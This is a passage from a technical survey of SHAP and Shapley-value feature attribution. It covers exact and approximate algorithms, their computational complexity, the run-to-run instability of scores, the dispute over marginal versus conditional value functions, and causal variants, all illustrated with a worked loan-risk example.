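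The interventional version uses a marginal value function and takes one reference point at a time. Some features meet the conditions on the path to a leaf only with the applicant's value, so they must be present for a mixed input to reach that leaf. Others meet the conditions only with the reference point's value, so they must be absent. If a leaf requires *a* features to be present and *b* to be absent, Shapley's rule adds (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)! times the leaf's prediction to the score of each of the *a* features, and subtracts *a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)! times the prediction from the score of each of the *b* features.

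The loan model has four leaves when written as a tree. For the applicant (1,1) and the reference point (0,0), debt's score accumulates as follows.

| Leaf (D, M) | Predicted risk | Debt must be | Change in debt's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.9 | present | +0.45 |
| (1,0) | 0.4 | present | +0.20 |
| (0,1) | 0.3 | absent | −0.15 |
| (0,0) | 0.1 | absent | −0.05 |

The total is 0.45, as before. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this method takes at most about T × L × D steps per reference point, regardless of the number of features. For an ensemble of 500 trees with depth 6 and 64 leaves each, it takes fewer than 20 million simple steps for 100 reference points.

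The path-dependent version needs no background data. It uses the number of training records that took each branch at each question, which is stored with the tree. If the feature in a question is absent, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by those numbers. On the way down, it keeps one running total for each coalition size instead of one for each coalition, which reduces the work to about T × L × D² steps. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe the scores as exact "for a specific form of value function".

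That value function depends on the order in which the tree tests the features. Suppose 40% of past applicants had both problems, 40% had neither, 10% had only debt and 10% had only missed payments. The average risk is 0.47, which leaves a gap of 0.43 to divide. Two trees can represent the loan model, one that tests debt first and one that tests missed payments first. They make the same prediction for every applicant.

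| Method | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about debt first | 0.315 | 0.115 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about missed payments first | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Marginal value function | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Conditional value function | 0.225 | 0.205 |

In the tree that tests debt first, knowing about the debt correctly raises the chance of missed payments to 80%. Knowing about the missed payments does not change the chance of debt, because the algorithm has already split the weight evenly at the top of the tree. The tree that tests missed payments first has the opposite fault, and the ranking of the two features reverses. In this loan example, the path-dependent version produces neither the conditional nor the marginal scores. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) also gives an example in which the published algorithm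 fails to compute the conditional scores it was meant to.

### Deep SHAP

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, scores the inputs of each unit separately and then combines the results in a single backward pass from the prediction to the features. It converts each score into a multiplier, which works like a slope, by dividing the score by the difference between the input's current value and its reference value. To find a feature's effect on the prediction, the algorithm multiplies the multipliers along each route from the feature to the prediction, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's difference from its reference value.

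The loan model can be written as a network with one unit that outputs its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise:

f = 0.1 + 0.3D + 0.2M + 0.3 × max(0, D + M − 1).

Between the reference point (0,0) and the applicant (1,1), the unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 1/2, so each feature receives 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15 through the unit. Adding the direct effects of 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.45 and 0.35, which are the exact scores.

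Deep SHAP is less accurate for the network f = 0.1 + 0.3 × max(0, 2D + M − 1). From the reference point to the applicant, the unit's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. Deep SHAP therefore gives debt a score of 0.4 and missed payments 0.2. The exact scores are 0.45 and 0.15, because debt alone turns the unit on and missed payments alone do not. Deep SHAP can't represent that difference because it uses a single slope for the whole move.

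The scores for individual units are exact if the unit is linear, has only one input, or takes the maximum of its inputs. For a maximum over M inputs, Lundberg and Lee give a method that takes about M² steps instead of M × 2^M. The error comes from combining the units as though the network were linear. The backward pass is fast, but it does not estimate the size of that error.

### Which models allow exact scores

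Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution, and #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of problem. These labels describe the worst case as models grow. Even when computing Shapley values is #P-hard for a type of model, a model of that type with 15 features has only 32,768 coalitions, and a computer can go through them all.

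Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features are independent, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction. The scores give the average by efficiency, since subtracting all of them from the prediction leaves the average. To compute the scores from averages, they need the total payoff of all coalitions of each size. They raise the probability that each feature has the applicant's value from p to (p + z)/(1 + z), compute the model's average under the new probabilities, and multiply it by (1 + z)^n, where n is the number of features. The result is a polynomial in z whose coefficients are the totals they need. Repeating this for n + 1 values of z gives enough equations to find the coefficients.

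In the loan model with the reference point (0,0), p is 0 for both features and the polynomial is 0.1 + 0.7z + 0.9z². The coefficients are the risk with no features present, the sum of the two single-feature risks (0.4 + 0.3), and the risk with both. Scoring a feature requires computing the polynomial for the other features twice, once with that feature present and once with it absent.

Exact Shapley scores take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that sum their trees' outputs, as long as the features are independent. Computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, which map any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is also #P-hard for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, even if the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and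 converts it into a probability. The conversion makes the problem hard, since scoring the sum alone takes one multiplication per feature.

Dependence between features makes conditional scores much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing them is NP-hard even when the model returns the value of one feature and all other features depend only on that one. The problem is #P-hard if the probabilities come directly from a table of records, although finding the average prediction takes only one pass through the table. TreeSHAP therefore cannot be modified to compute exact conditional scores in polynomial time unless #P-hard problems can be solved that quickly.

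*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to marginal value functions and single reference points. Together, the two papers give the following results.

| Model | Independent features | Table of records, marginal | Table of records, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up tree outputs | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
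| Ensembles whose trees vote on a decision | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | #P-hard | not polynomial unless P = NP | #P-hard |

For the models in the first row, Marzouk and colleagues also found polynomial-time algorithms for marginal scores when the data come from a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features. Such a model covers more kinds of dependence between features than a table of records does.

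A short construction shows why scores can be harder to compute when trees vote than when their outputs are added. Given a logical formula with m clauses that must all be true, the ensemble has one tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause is true and a certain extra feature is present, and m − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority for yes then requires every clause to be true. If the applicant's features are all 1 and the reference point's are all 0, each coalition of the other features corresponds to one assignment of true and false to the formula's variables. The extra feature has a positive score exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so computing this score, even with a single reference point, is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

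This is consistent with the success of sampling, which keeps the absolute error small for any model with a bounded output. The relative error can still be large, as in the example with 20 features. Arenas and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) that for some simple logical formulas, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small relative error, under standard assumptions. Under similar assumptions, even finding which of two features has the higher score is intractable for these formulas.

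### Better samples and guaranteed bounds

Kernel SHAP's accuracy depends on which coalitions it samples. With ten features, if it samples coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, 39% of them have one or nine members and only 7% have five. Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) samples coalitions according to how much each can affect the result of the regression, which makes all nine sizes equally likely, at 11% each.

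Comparing such estimators on a neural network requires the exact scores, which until recently were available only for small inputs. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) introduced VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact scores for larger inputs. On three datasets, they found that Leverage SHAP had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP, as earlier studies had found on smaller problems. A third estimator, TreeMSR, which approximates the payoffs with a tree ensemble, did well on some networks and badly on others.

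VeriSHAP uses methods for proving that a network behaves safely. Given a range for each input, these methods compute a range that is certain to contain the output. VeriSHAP applies them to groups of coalitions at once. A group consists of all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others, with the remaining features undecided. If a group includes r features and excludes s − r, its total weight in Shapley's formula is 1/[(s + 1) × C(s, r)]. Multiplying each group's weight by its lowest possible contribution and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the score. Using the highest possible contributions gives an upper bound. The algorithm then picks an undecided feature, splits a group into coalitions with and without it, and computes tighter bounds.

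In the loan example, debt adds between 0.3 and 0.6, so its score must lie in that range. Splitting on missed payments produces two groups, each with a weight of 1/2. Debt adds exactly 0.3 in one group and exactly 0.6 in the other, so the bounds meet at 0.45. With more features, VeriSHAP saves work because it never has to split a group in which the contribution is constant.

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on ten inputs for each of several networks, with 100 reference points and a ten-minute limit. A program that goes through every coalition was faster for up to 20 features, but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP found exact scores for inputs with up to 25 features, taking a median of 316 seconds at that size. For a network with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every score to within 10% of the network's output, but couldn't reach 1% before the time limit. On three other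 datasets with fewer than 60 features, it failed to produce tight bounds.

The number of features poorly predicts how long exact scores take to compute. For an image of a digit divided into 64 patches, VeriSHAP computed them in 34 seconds, despite more than 10^19 coalitions, because large groups of coalitions produced the same output. Computation time also depends on the type of network. On a mushroom dataset, exact scores took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear units and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units.

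Kernel SHAP is still quicker for a rough answer, but a single run doesn't show how large its error is, so Boetius and colleagues ran it 100 times to measure the spread. At the largest sample size that fitted in memory, the 100 runs took 346 seconds for the mushroom network, far longer than the exact calculation, and the estimates were still less accurate.

### Inputs with thousands of tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If every token is a feature, a single random order for a 1,000-token document takes 1,001 model runs, and a hundred orders take about 100,000. VeriSHAP's largest tabular test had 60 features, so guaranteed bounds are infeasible at this scale.

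The simplest remedy is to use larger features. If whole sentences are the players, a document of 40 sentences needs only 41 runs per order, although the scores don't measure the effect of individual words. An analyst can then divide an important sentence's score among its words. This division considers only orders in which the words of each sentence are added consecutively, so the results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped players.

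Another option is to fit a faster model, such as a tree ensemble, to the language model's outputs for a few thousand versions of the text with tokens removed. TreeSHAP can then compute exact scores for the tree ensemble, but how well they explain the language model depends on how closely the ensemble fits its outputs. FastSHAP, from 2022, trains a separate network to produce the scores directly. This is worthwhile only when many explanations of the same model are needed, and the network's errors are hard to detect on long inputs because there are no exact scores to compare them with.

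### Scores that change between runs

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (January 2026) measures how much the scores change when someone repeats the same explanation. There are three sources of randomness. Retraining can produce a slightly different model, a new sample of background data changes the value function, and Kernel SHAP may draw different coalitions. The researchers varied the first two separately, training the model five times with the explanation settings fixed and then drawing five sets of background data for the same trained model. Each set had 100 records, a number that SHAP's own tutorials often use. In each experiment, the researchers compared all ten pairs of runs for every person in the test data.

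For an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the changes were often large enough to alter the explanation a person would read. The background records were drawn at random, and the model was not retrained.

| Dataset | People | Top feature differed between two runs | Top three differed between two runs | Top feature differed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% | 8.1% |
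| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% | 67.7% |

The scores changed little between runs. The researchers suggest that many features had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The rankings could differ even when the model's prediction was confident. The model gave one German applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but two runs for this applicant had no top-three features in common. The top three were the amount of credit, the number of existing loans and the loan's duration in one run, and savings, the current account and credit history in the other. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

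Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and Kernel SHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, which is all of them. It therefore did not sample coalitions, and the differences in that row come from the choice of 100 background records. An exact algorithm such as VeriSHAP would have returned the same unstable rankings from the same records. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than new background data on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

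Using more background records reduces disagreement between explanations, but the computation grows in proportion. With 1,600 records instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top-three features on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records almost eliminated the disagreement. Using all the training records did not do the same on German Credit, because Kernel SHAP still sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions that its 16 features form. A method that selects more representative background records reduced how often the top feature changed on Give Me Some Credit only from 42.9% to 32.0%.

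Replacing the background data with 100 cluster averages made the scores almost identical from run to run, but it also changed what they measured. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations based on cluster averages differed in their top three features from the explanation based on all the training records. With 100 randomly chosen records, the figure was 6%.

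## The dispute over absent features, from 2019

More background records make marginal scores steadier, but they don't show whether a method should draw absent features from their marginal distribution. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional value function, but for Kernel SHAP they assumed independent features, which makes the value function marginal.

Let x be the applicant, X a randomly chosen past applicant, S the features that are present and R the rest. The conditional value function is

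v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ] − E[f(X)],

and the marginal value function is

v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)] − E[f(X)].

The conditional version averages the predictions for past applicants who match our applicant on the features in S. The marginal version takes every past applicant, overwrites the features in S with our applicant's values, and averages the predictions for these mixed applications. If the features are independent, the two averages are equal.

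Features in real data are rarely independent, and two groups drew opposite conclusions from this. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) kept SHAP's definition and tried to correct the algorithm. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the algorithm's shortcut was right and the definition was wrong. They wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, and they named Aas and colleagues as an example. Each group knew the other's case, since Janzing and colleagues thank both Lundberg and Løland for their comments.

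### A postcode flag that the model ignores

Adding a third feature to the loan example illustrates the dispute. Suppose debt (D) and missed payments (M) are independent and each is present in half of past applicants. The form also records a postcode flag, Z, which is 1 for addresses in a certain area. Z always equals D in the bank's records, but the model doesn't use Z, so the risk is still 0.1 + 0.3D + 0.2M + 0.3DM.

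Our applicant is now (1,1,1), with a risk of 0.9. The average risk is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.425, which leaves 0.475 to divide among the features.

| Features present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| M | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Z | 0 | 0.225 |
| D and M | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| D and Z | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| M and Z | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| D, M and Z | 0.475 | 0.475 |

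The columns differ only where the flag is present without debt. Under the conditional value function, the flag implies that the applicant is in debt, so it has the same effect as debt. Under the marginal value function, the flag has no effect.

The marginal scores are easy to compute because Z never contributes anything. Debt contributes 0.225 if it is added before missed payments and 0.3 if it is added after them, so its score is the average, 0.2625. Missed payments contribute 0.175 if they are added before debt and 0.25 if they are added after it, so their score is 0.2125.

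The conditional scores average each feature's contribution over the six possible orders of debt (D), the flag (Z) and missed payments (M). Whichever of D and Z comes second adds nothing, because its value is already known from the other. Debt adds 0.225 in each of the two orders where it comes first, 0.3 in the order M, D, Z, and 0 in the other three. Its score is therefore (0.225 + 0.225 + 0.3)/6 = 0.125, and the flag's score is the same. Missed payments add 0.175 in each of the two orders where they come first and 0.25 in each of the other four, for a score of 0.225.

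| Value function | Debt | Missed payments | Postcode flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.2625 | 0.2125 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.125 |

Both rows add up to 0.475, but debt ranks first in one and missed payments in the other. A flag that the calculation doesn't use gets nothing in one row and as much as debt in the other.

### Crediting only what the model uses

Many people will find it absurd that Z gets any score. Merrick and Taly adapt Datta and colleagues' example of a removals firm to show that giving a score to a feature the model ignores can also matter morally. In their version, the model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. Of the applicants, 90% are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1 and the average output is 0.9. A conditional value function splits the difference of 0.1 equally between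 sex and lifting, so a rule based only on sex appears to depend equally on sex and strength. A marginal value function gives the whole 0.1 to sex. Merrick and Taly prove that if changing a feature never changes the model's output, its marginal score is zero, whatever distribution the background data come from.

Janzing and colleagues explain that the null player axiom applies to the game, not the model, so it does not guarantee a score of zero for an input the model ignores. In the conditional game, Z is not a null player, because the coalition that contains only Z has a payoff of 0.225. Shapley's rule therefore correctly gives Z a nonzero score, even though the model ignores it.

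Their main argument is causal. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Debt and postcode may influence each other in complicated ways in the world, but inside the program only the entered values cause the output. To measure an entered value's influence, the analyst sets it by hand and leaves the others alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X = x. Setting Z to 1 does not change the distribution of D, whereas observing that Z is 1 changes what the analyst should believe about D. For the program's inputs, the expected output under do(Xₛ = xₛ) is exactly the marginal formula, so the analyst doesn't need to know what causes debt.

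Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to scores for features that a model does not use, but they doubted that scores should average over data at all. One of their examples, which Janzing and colleagues retell, is a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. The first is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for 10%. Someone with a 2 on both gets scores of 0.1 and 0.9, although the model uses both features in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value explains more of why this person's total is above average.

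The reply is convincing if the question is about the average. The issue doesn't arise with a single reference point, as in Baseline Shapley, though somebody has to choose that point.

Even people who reject conditional scores must choose a distribution for the absent features, and the choice can change the scores greatly. Kernel SHAP draws the absent features together from one record, so they remain consistent with each other. Quantitative Input Influence draws each one separately, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method weights all possible values equally. Merrick and Taly compared the three on a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. For one person with no capital gains, that feature scored −0.03 with either of the first two methods and −0.79 with equal weights. More than 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, but a value drawn evenly from the whole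 range is almost never zero, so the score of −0.79 comes from comparing this person with people who are rare in the data.

### Crediting what a feature reveals

Aas and colleagues instead ask what the best guess of the prediction would be if someone knew only some of the features. Under squared error, this is the conditional expectation. A person who knew that our applicant's flag was 1 would guess a risk of 0.65 rather than 0.425, so the flag is informative whether or not the model uses it.

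The conditional expectation is hard to estimate because few past applicants match on several features at once, and with continuous features none may match exactly. Aas and colleagues tried three approaches. The first assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. The second keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal one only for the dependence between features. The third gives each past record a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from the applicant on the features in S. As σ grows, the weights become equal and the method reduces to Kernel SHAP. This third approach worked well for coalitions of up to three features, so they used it for those and the normal distribution for larger ones.

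In a simulation with ten skewed, dependent features, the average error of the scores was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for the combined method. The version of TreeSHAP that was supposed to account for dependence did no better than Kernel SHAP. Another test used real data, with a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the risk most according to the combined method lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP.

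Janzing and colleagues also ran tests, using linear models. They took a feature's true score to be its weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal score, and found larger errors for conditional scores. Aas and colleagues had likewise measured errors against exact conditional scores, and their results favored conditional scores. These experiments measure how well each algorithm estimates its own target, so they can't show which target is right.

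In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) compared marginal and conditional scores using a standard that doesn't assume either side is right. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were close to one of these values and the remaining fifteen were close to the other. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores failed far less often.

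The marginal scores failed because of the mixed inputs. If a coalition contains some features close to 1 and the algorithm fills in the rest from a point close to 0, the algorithm creates an outlier. The model then flags coalitions that contain nothing unusual. This is good evidence that marginal scores can mislead, although Frye and colleagues chose a task in which dependence between features is central.

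Frye and colleagues also showed that when a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, conditional scores describe the data as much as the model, because the expected prediction given some features is then the probability of the outcome given those features. To check this, they trained a model to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and divided the accuracy among the features, much as the regression work had divided R². The results agreed with the average conditional scores of the original model.

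For larger inputs, they proposed training a second model to predict the first model's output from an incomplete input. The second model's squared error is lowest when it returns the conditional expectation, so it learns the value function directly. On the drug data, its error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for marginal sampling and a best achievable error of 0.0436. That small dataset was the only one of four on which they could calculate the best achievable error.

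### True to the model or to the data

Frye and colleagues cite *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, as an overview of the debate.

In the loan example, suppose a second bank uses the same formula with Z in place of D, so that its model depends on the postcode instead of the debt. The two models make the same prediction for every applicant in the records. Their conditional scores are also the same, at 0.125, 0.225 and 0.125, but the marginal score of 0.2625 moves from debt to the postcode flag.

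Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage that conditional scores don't distinguish between models that behave identically on the data. For our applicant this is a serious drawback. Paying off the debt would lower the risk at the first bank but not at the second, where only moving house would help. Someone who wants to know what a bank does with the answers on a form needs the marginal scores.

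An auditor may instead want to know whether the predictions follow the postcode, whichever column the program reads, if the postcode stands in for debt or for something the law forbids a bank to consider. Kumar and colleagues connect conditional scores with this kind of indirect influence and mention redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a proxy. Conditional scores can reveal such a connection, but the auditor can't use them to determine which of the two banks has the postcode in its formula.

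### Redundant features, impossible inputs and additivity

Kumar and colleagues called the choice between value functions a catch-22, and they had objections to each.

They object to conditional scores because adding a redundant feature changes the scores of all the others. If the bank deletes the flag Z from the form, debt scores 0.2625 and missed payments 0.2125. With Z on the form, debt and Z score 0.125 each. Their total of 0.25 is less than debt scored alone, and missed payments now scores higher than debt. The distortion grows with more copies. If ten features on the form all carried the same information as debt, each would score about 0.023, against 0.243 for missed payments. Two auditors who disagree about which columns count as features will therefore publish different results for the same model and predictions.

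A partial reply is to group features that go together. Aas and colleagues sorted their 28 mortgage features into twelve groups by correlation and added up the scores within each group. In the loan example, this gives debt and the flag a combined score of 0.25 against 0.225, putting them back on top. Treating the pair as one player before computing any scores restores the original 0.2625 and 0.2125 exactly. This works cleanly only because Z is a perfect copy of D. When features overlap partly, someone has to decide how much overlap is enough to group them.

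Marginal scores don't have this problem as long as the model ignores the copy, but they depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the other two. Filling in the third at random almost certainly produces an input where that relationship doesn't hold. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's output there has little to do with what it learned.

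Suppose the bank's model contains an extra term, −0.4D(1 − Z), which lowers the predicted risk of people who are in debt but live outside the flagged area. No one in the records fits that description, so the term is zero for every past applicant and their predictions don't change. The marginal scores do change, to 0.1625 for debt, 0.2125 for missed payments and 0.1 for the flag, which makes missed payments the top feature. The conditional scores stay the same. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues found in 2020 that explanations computed from unrealistic inputs can be made to conceal a model's bias.

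Defenders of marginal scores can answer that the extra term is part of the model, so an explanation of the model should include it. They can add that an input can be possible even if it never appears in the records. If our applicant pays off the debt and stays at the same address, the new application is (0,1,1), a combination the bank has never seen. Asking what would happen then means asking how the model behaves outside its data. This answer works for postcodes, but not for a feature that is by definition the product of two others, or for an image assembled from the pixels of two different digits.

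The last objection applies to both value functions and concerns the additivity axiom. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the expected prediction is zero, so only the full coalition can have a nonzero payoff, and every feature gets an equal share of it. Inputs of 0.1 and 10 give a prediction of 1 and score 0.5 each, just as two inputs of 1 would. A person who reads a score as a measure of how strongly the output responds to a feature will be badly wrong.

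The equal split has some justification, since neither input has any effect on the average without the other. The objection also omits a practical use of additivity. Additivity lets Merrick and Taly write a marginal score as the average of scores from single reference points, so they can compute a confidence interval when they use a sample of those points. In their model of hourly bicycle rentals, 100 reference points gave the hour of day a score of −10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15. With the whole test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

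The separate scores also show effects that mostly cancel out in the average. The hour had a tiny average score because its effect was positive against some reference points and negative against others, but it had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

### Adding causal knowledge

Conditional scores treat the link between debt and postcode as symmetrical, but causes have a direction. Debt may affect postcode, because people in debt may have to move to a cheaper area. Or postcode may affect debt, because high rents in the area may push people into debt. Three methods use knowledge of these real-world causes, which Janzing and colleagues had deliberately left out.

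Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and two other colleagues proposed in 2019, keep the conditional value function but drop the symmetry axiom. They average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. The method needs only a partial ranking of the features, so it works with incomplete causal knowledge. Without any causal knowledge, it allows all orders and gives the ordinary conditional scores.

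If debt causes the flag, the allowed orders are D Z M, D M Z and M D Z. The flag always comes after debt and adds nothing, so it scores 0. Debt adds 0.225, 0.225 and 0.3, an average of 0.25, and missed payments score 0.225. Kumar and colleagues write that a redundant effect would leave the remaining scores unchanged under this method. That is not quite right if the allowed orders have equal weight, because the scores without Z were 0.2625 and 0.2125. They change because debt comes before missed payments in two of the three allowed orders, but in only half of the orders without Z.

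Causal Shapley values average over all feature orders but change the value function to the expected prediction after an intervention in the world, E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)]. An analyst has to know enough about the causes to say how setting one feature would change the others. If debt causes the flag, moving someone to another address does not change their debt, and the scores equal the marginal ones. If the flag causes debt, moving them changes both, and the scores equal the conditional ones.

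*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DAG-SHAP, the newest of the three. It requires a complete causal graph, with an arrow from each feature to everything it directly affects, including the prediction. No chain of arrows may lead back to its start. The arrows are the players. An arrow in the coalition carries the applicant's value for the feature it starts from, while that feature's arrows outside the coalition carry values from the background data. An arrow into a feature must join before any arrow out of it. A feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores.

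If debt causes the flag, no arrow leads from the flag to the prediction, so the flag scores 0. If the flag causes debt, the arrow from flag to debt must join first. That arrow already raises debt to 1, so debt's own arrow adds nothing.

| Method | Scores if debt causes the flag (D, M, Z) | Scores if the flag causes debt (D, M, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 0.25, 0.225, 0 | 0, 0.225, 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.2625, 0.2125, 0 | 0.125, 0.225, 0.125 |
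| DAG-SHAP | 0.2625, 0.2125, 0 | 0, 0.225, 0.25 |

Under all three, Z should get a score of zero if it is merely an effect of debt. If Z is the cause of debt, two of them give Z the highest score and debt a score of zero, even though the formula uses debt and not Z. These scores make sense as an explanation of how the applicant came to have a high risk, but they would be false as a description of the bank's formula.

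A third possibility is that something the bank doesn't record, such as losing a job, causes both. Fixing the flag then has no effect on debt, so the flag's causal Shapley value is 0. Neither feature causes the other, so asymmetric Shapley values don't put either one first, and the flag gets 0.125. DAG-SHAP rules this case out by assuming that the graph of recorded features accounts for all the dependence between them.

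Asymmetric values and DAG-SHAP look very similar when one feature is a perfect copy of another. They differ when an effect is partly independent of its cause and also interacts with it. The population from the TreeSHAP example, where the two problems usually occur together, illustrates this if we assume that debt causes missed payments. The gap to divide is again 0.43.

| Method | Debt | Missed payments |
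|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.315 | 0.115 |
| Asymmetric | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The asymmetric method always adds debt before missed payments, so debt is never credited with the effect of combining the two. Sun and colleagues object to this. In DAG-SHAP, the arrow from debt to missed payments must be added before the arrow from missed payments to the prediction, but debt's direct arrow to the prediction can be added last. In that case the direct arrow contributes 0.3, because both problems then affect the prediction.

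Sun and colleagues list four properties that a causal attribution should have and state that only their method satisfies all of them. The properties are efficiency, that scores follow causal effects and not correlations, that a feature can gain from cooperating with its own effects, and that it gets credit only for influence that originates with it. These demands are reasonable, but not everybody shares them. Marginal scores fail the causal requirement by this standard, yet Janzing and colleagues defended them as the causally correct choice, because they meant causes inside the program and not, as Sun and colleagues do, causes in the world.

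The larger problem is obtaining the graph. A bank knows its own formula, but it rarely knows whether its customers' debts led to their addresses or the reverse, and the answer may differ between customers. Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' heavy dependence on this prior knowledge a significant limitation. In the loan example, reversing one arrow changes the flag's DAG-SHAP score from 0 to 0.25, and the bank can't tell from its records which direction is right, because the flag and debt always agree.

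## The first counterfactual data points built from SHAP scores, 2019 to 2020

All of these methods give a refused applicant a list of scores, but the applicant may prefer to know which application the bank would accept. Wachter and colleagues had shown in 2017 how to find one without computing any scores. They keep the trained model fixed and look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

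where x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The number λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with moving away from x. The search finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

They measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the recorded values from their own median, and adding up the results. In the linear model from earlier, the risk is 0.5 − 0.01 × income + 0.1 × missed payments, so the person who earns £20,000 and has missed three payments has a risk of 0.6. The target is 0.5. Suppose the median absolute deviation is £8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Having one fewer missed payment reaches the target at a distance of 1, while earning £10,000 more reaches it at a distance of 1.25,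 so the closest counterfactual has two missed payments. With λ at 50 or below, the best x′ is the original application. With λ at 500, the best x′ has a risk of 0.51 and 2.1 missed payments, because the formula doesn't require whole numbers.

Measuring distance by adding up absolute changes tends to produce sparse counterfactuals. If the distance used squared changes instead, the closest point in this example would combine £3,900 more income with 0.61 fewer missed payments.

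Wachter and colleagues saw both problems in a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When the search used squared, unscaled changes, it gave the race variable, which can only be 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's earlier grade average became −1.6 and another's 8.4. With scaled absolute changes, the earlier grades stayed the same and only the exam result and sometimes race changed. For both Black students in their table, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

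In a second example, on diabetes risk, they kept every feature within the range of the training data. This rules out impossible values of single features but not impossible combinations of them. They defend treating the features as independent by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals to spot errors in their records without a causal model.

### Rathi's pipeline

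In *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, Rathi (2019) used SHAP scores to choose which features to change. The four-step method answers questions of the form "why P and not Q?", where P is the class the model predicted and Q is another class the user names.

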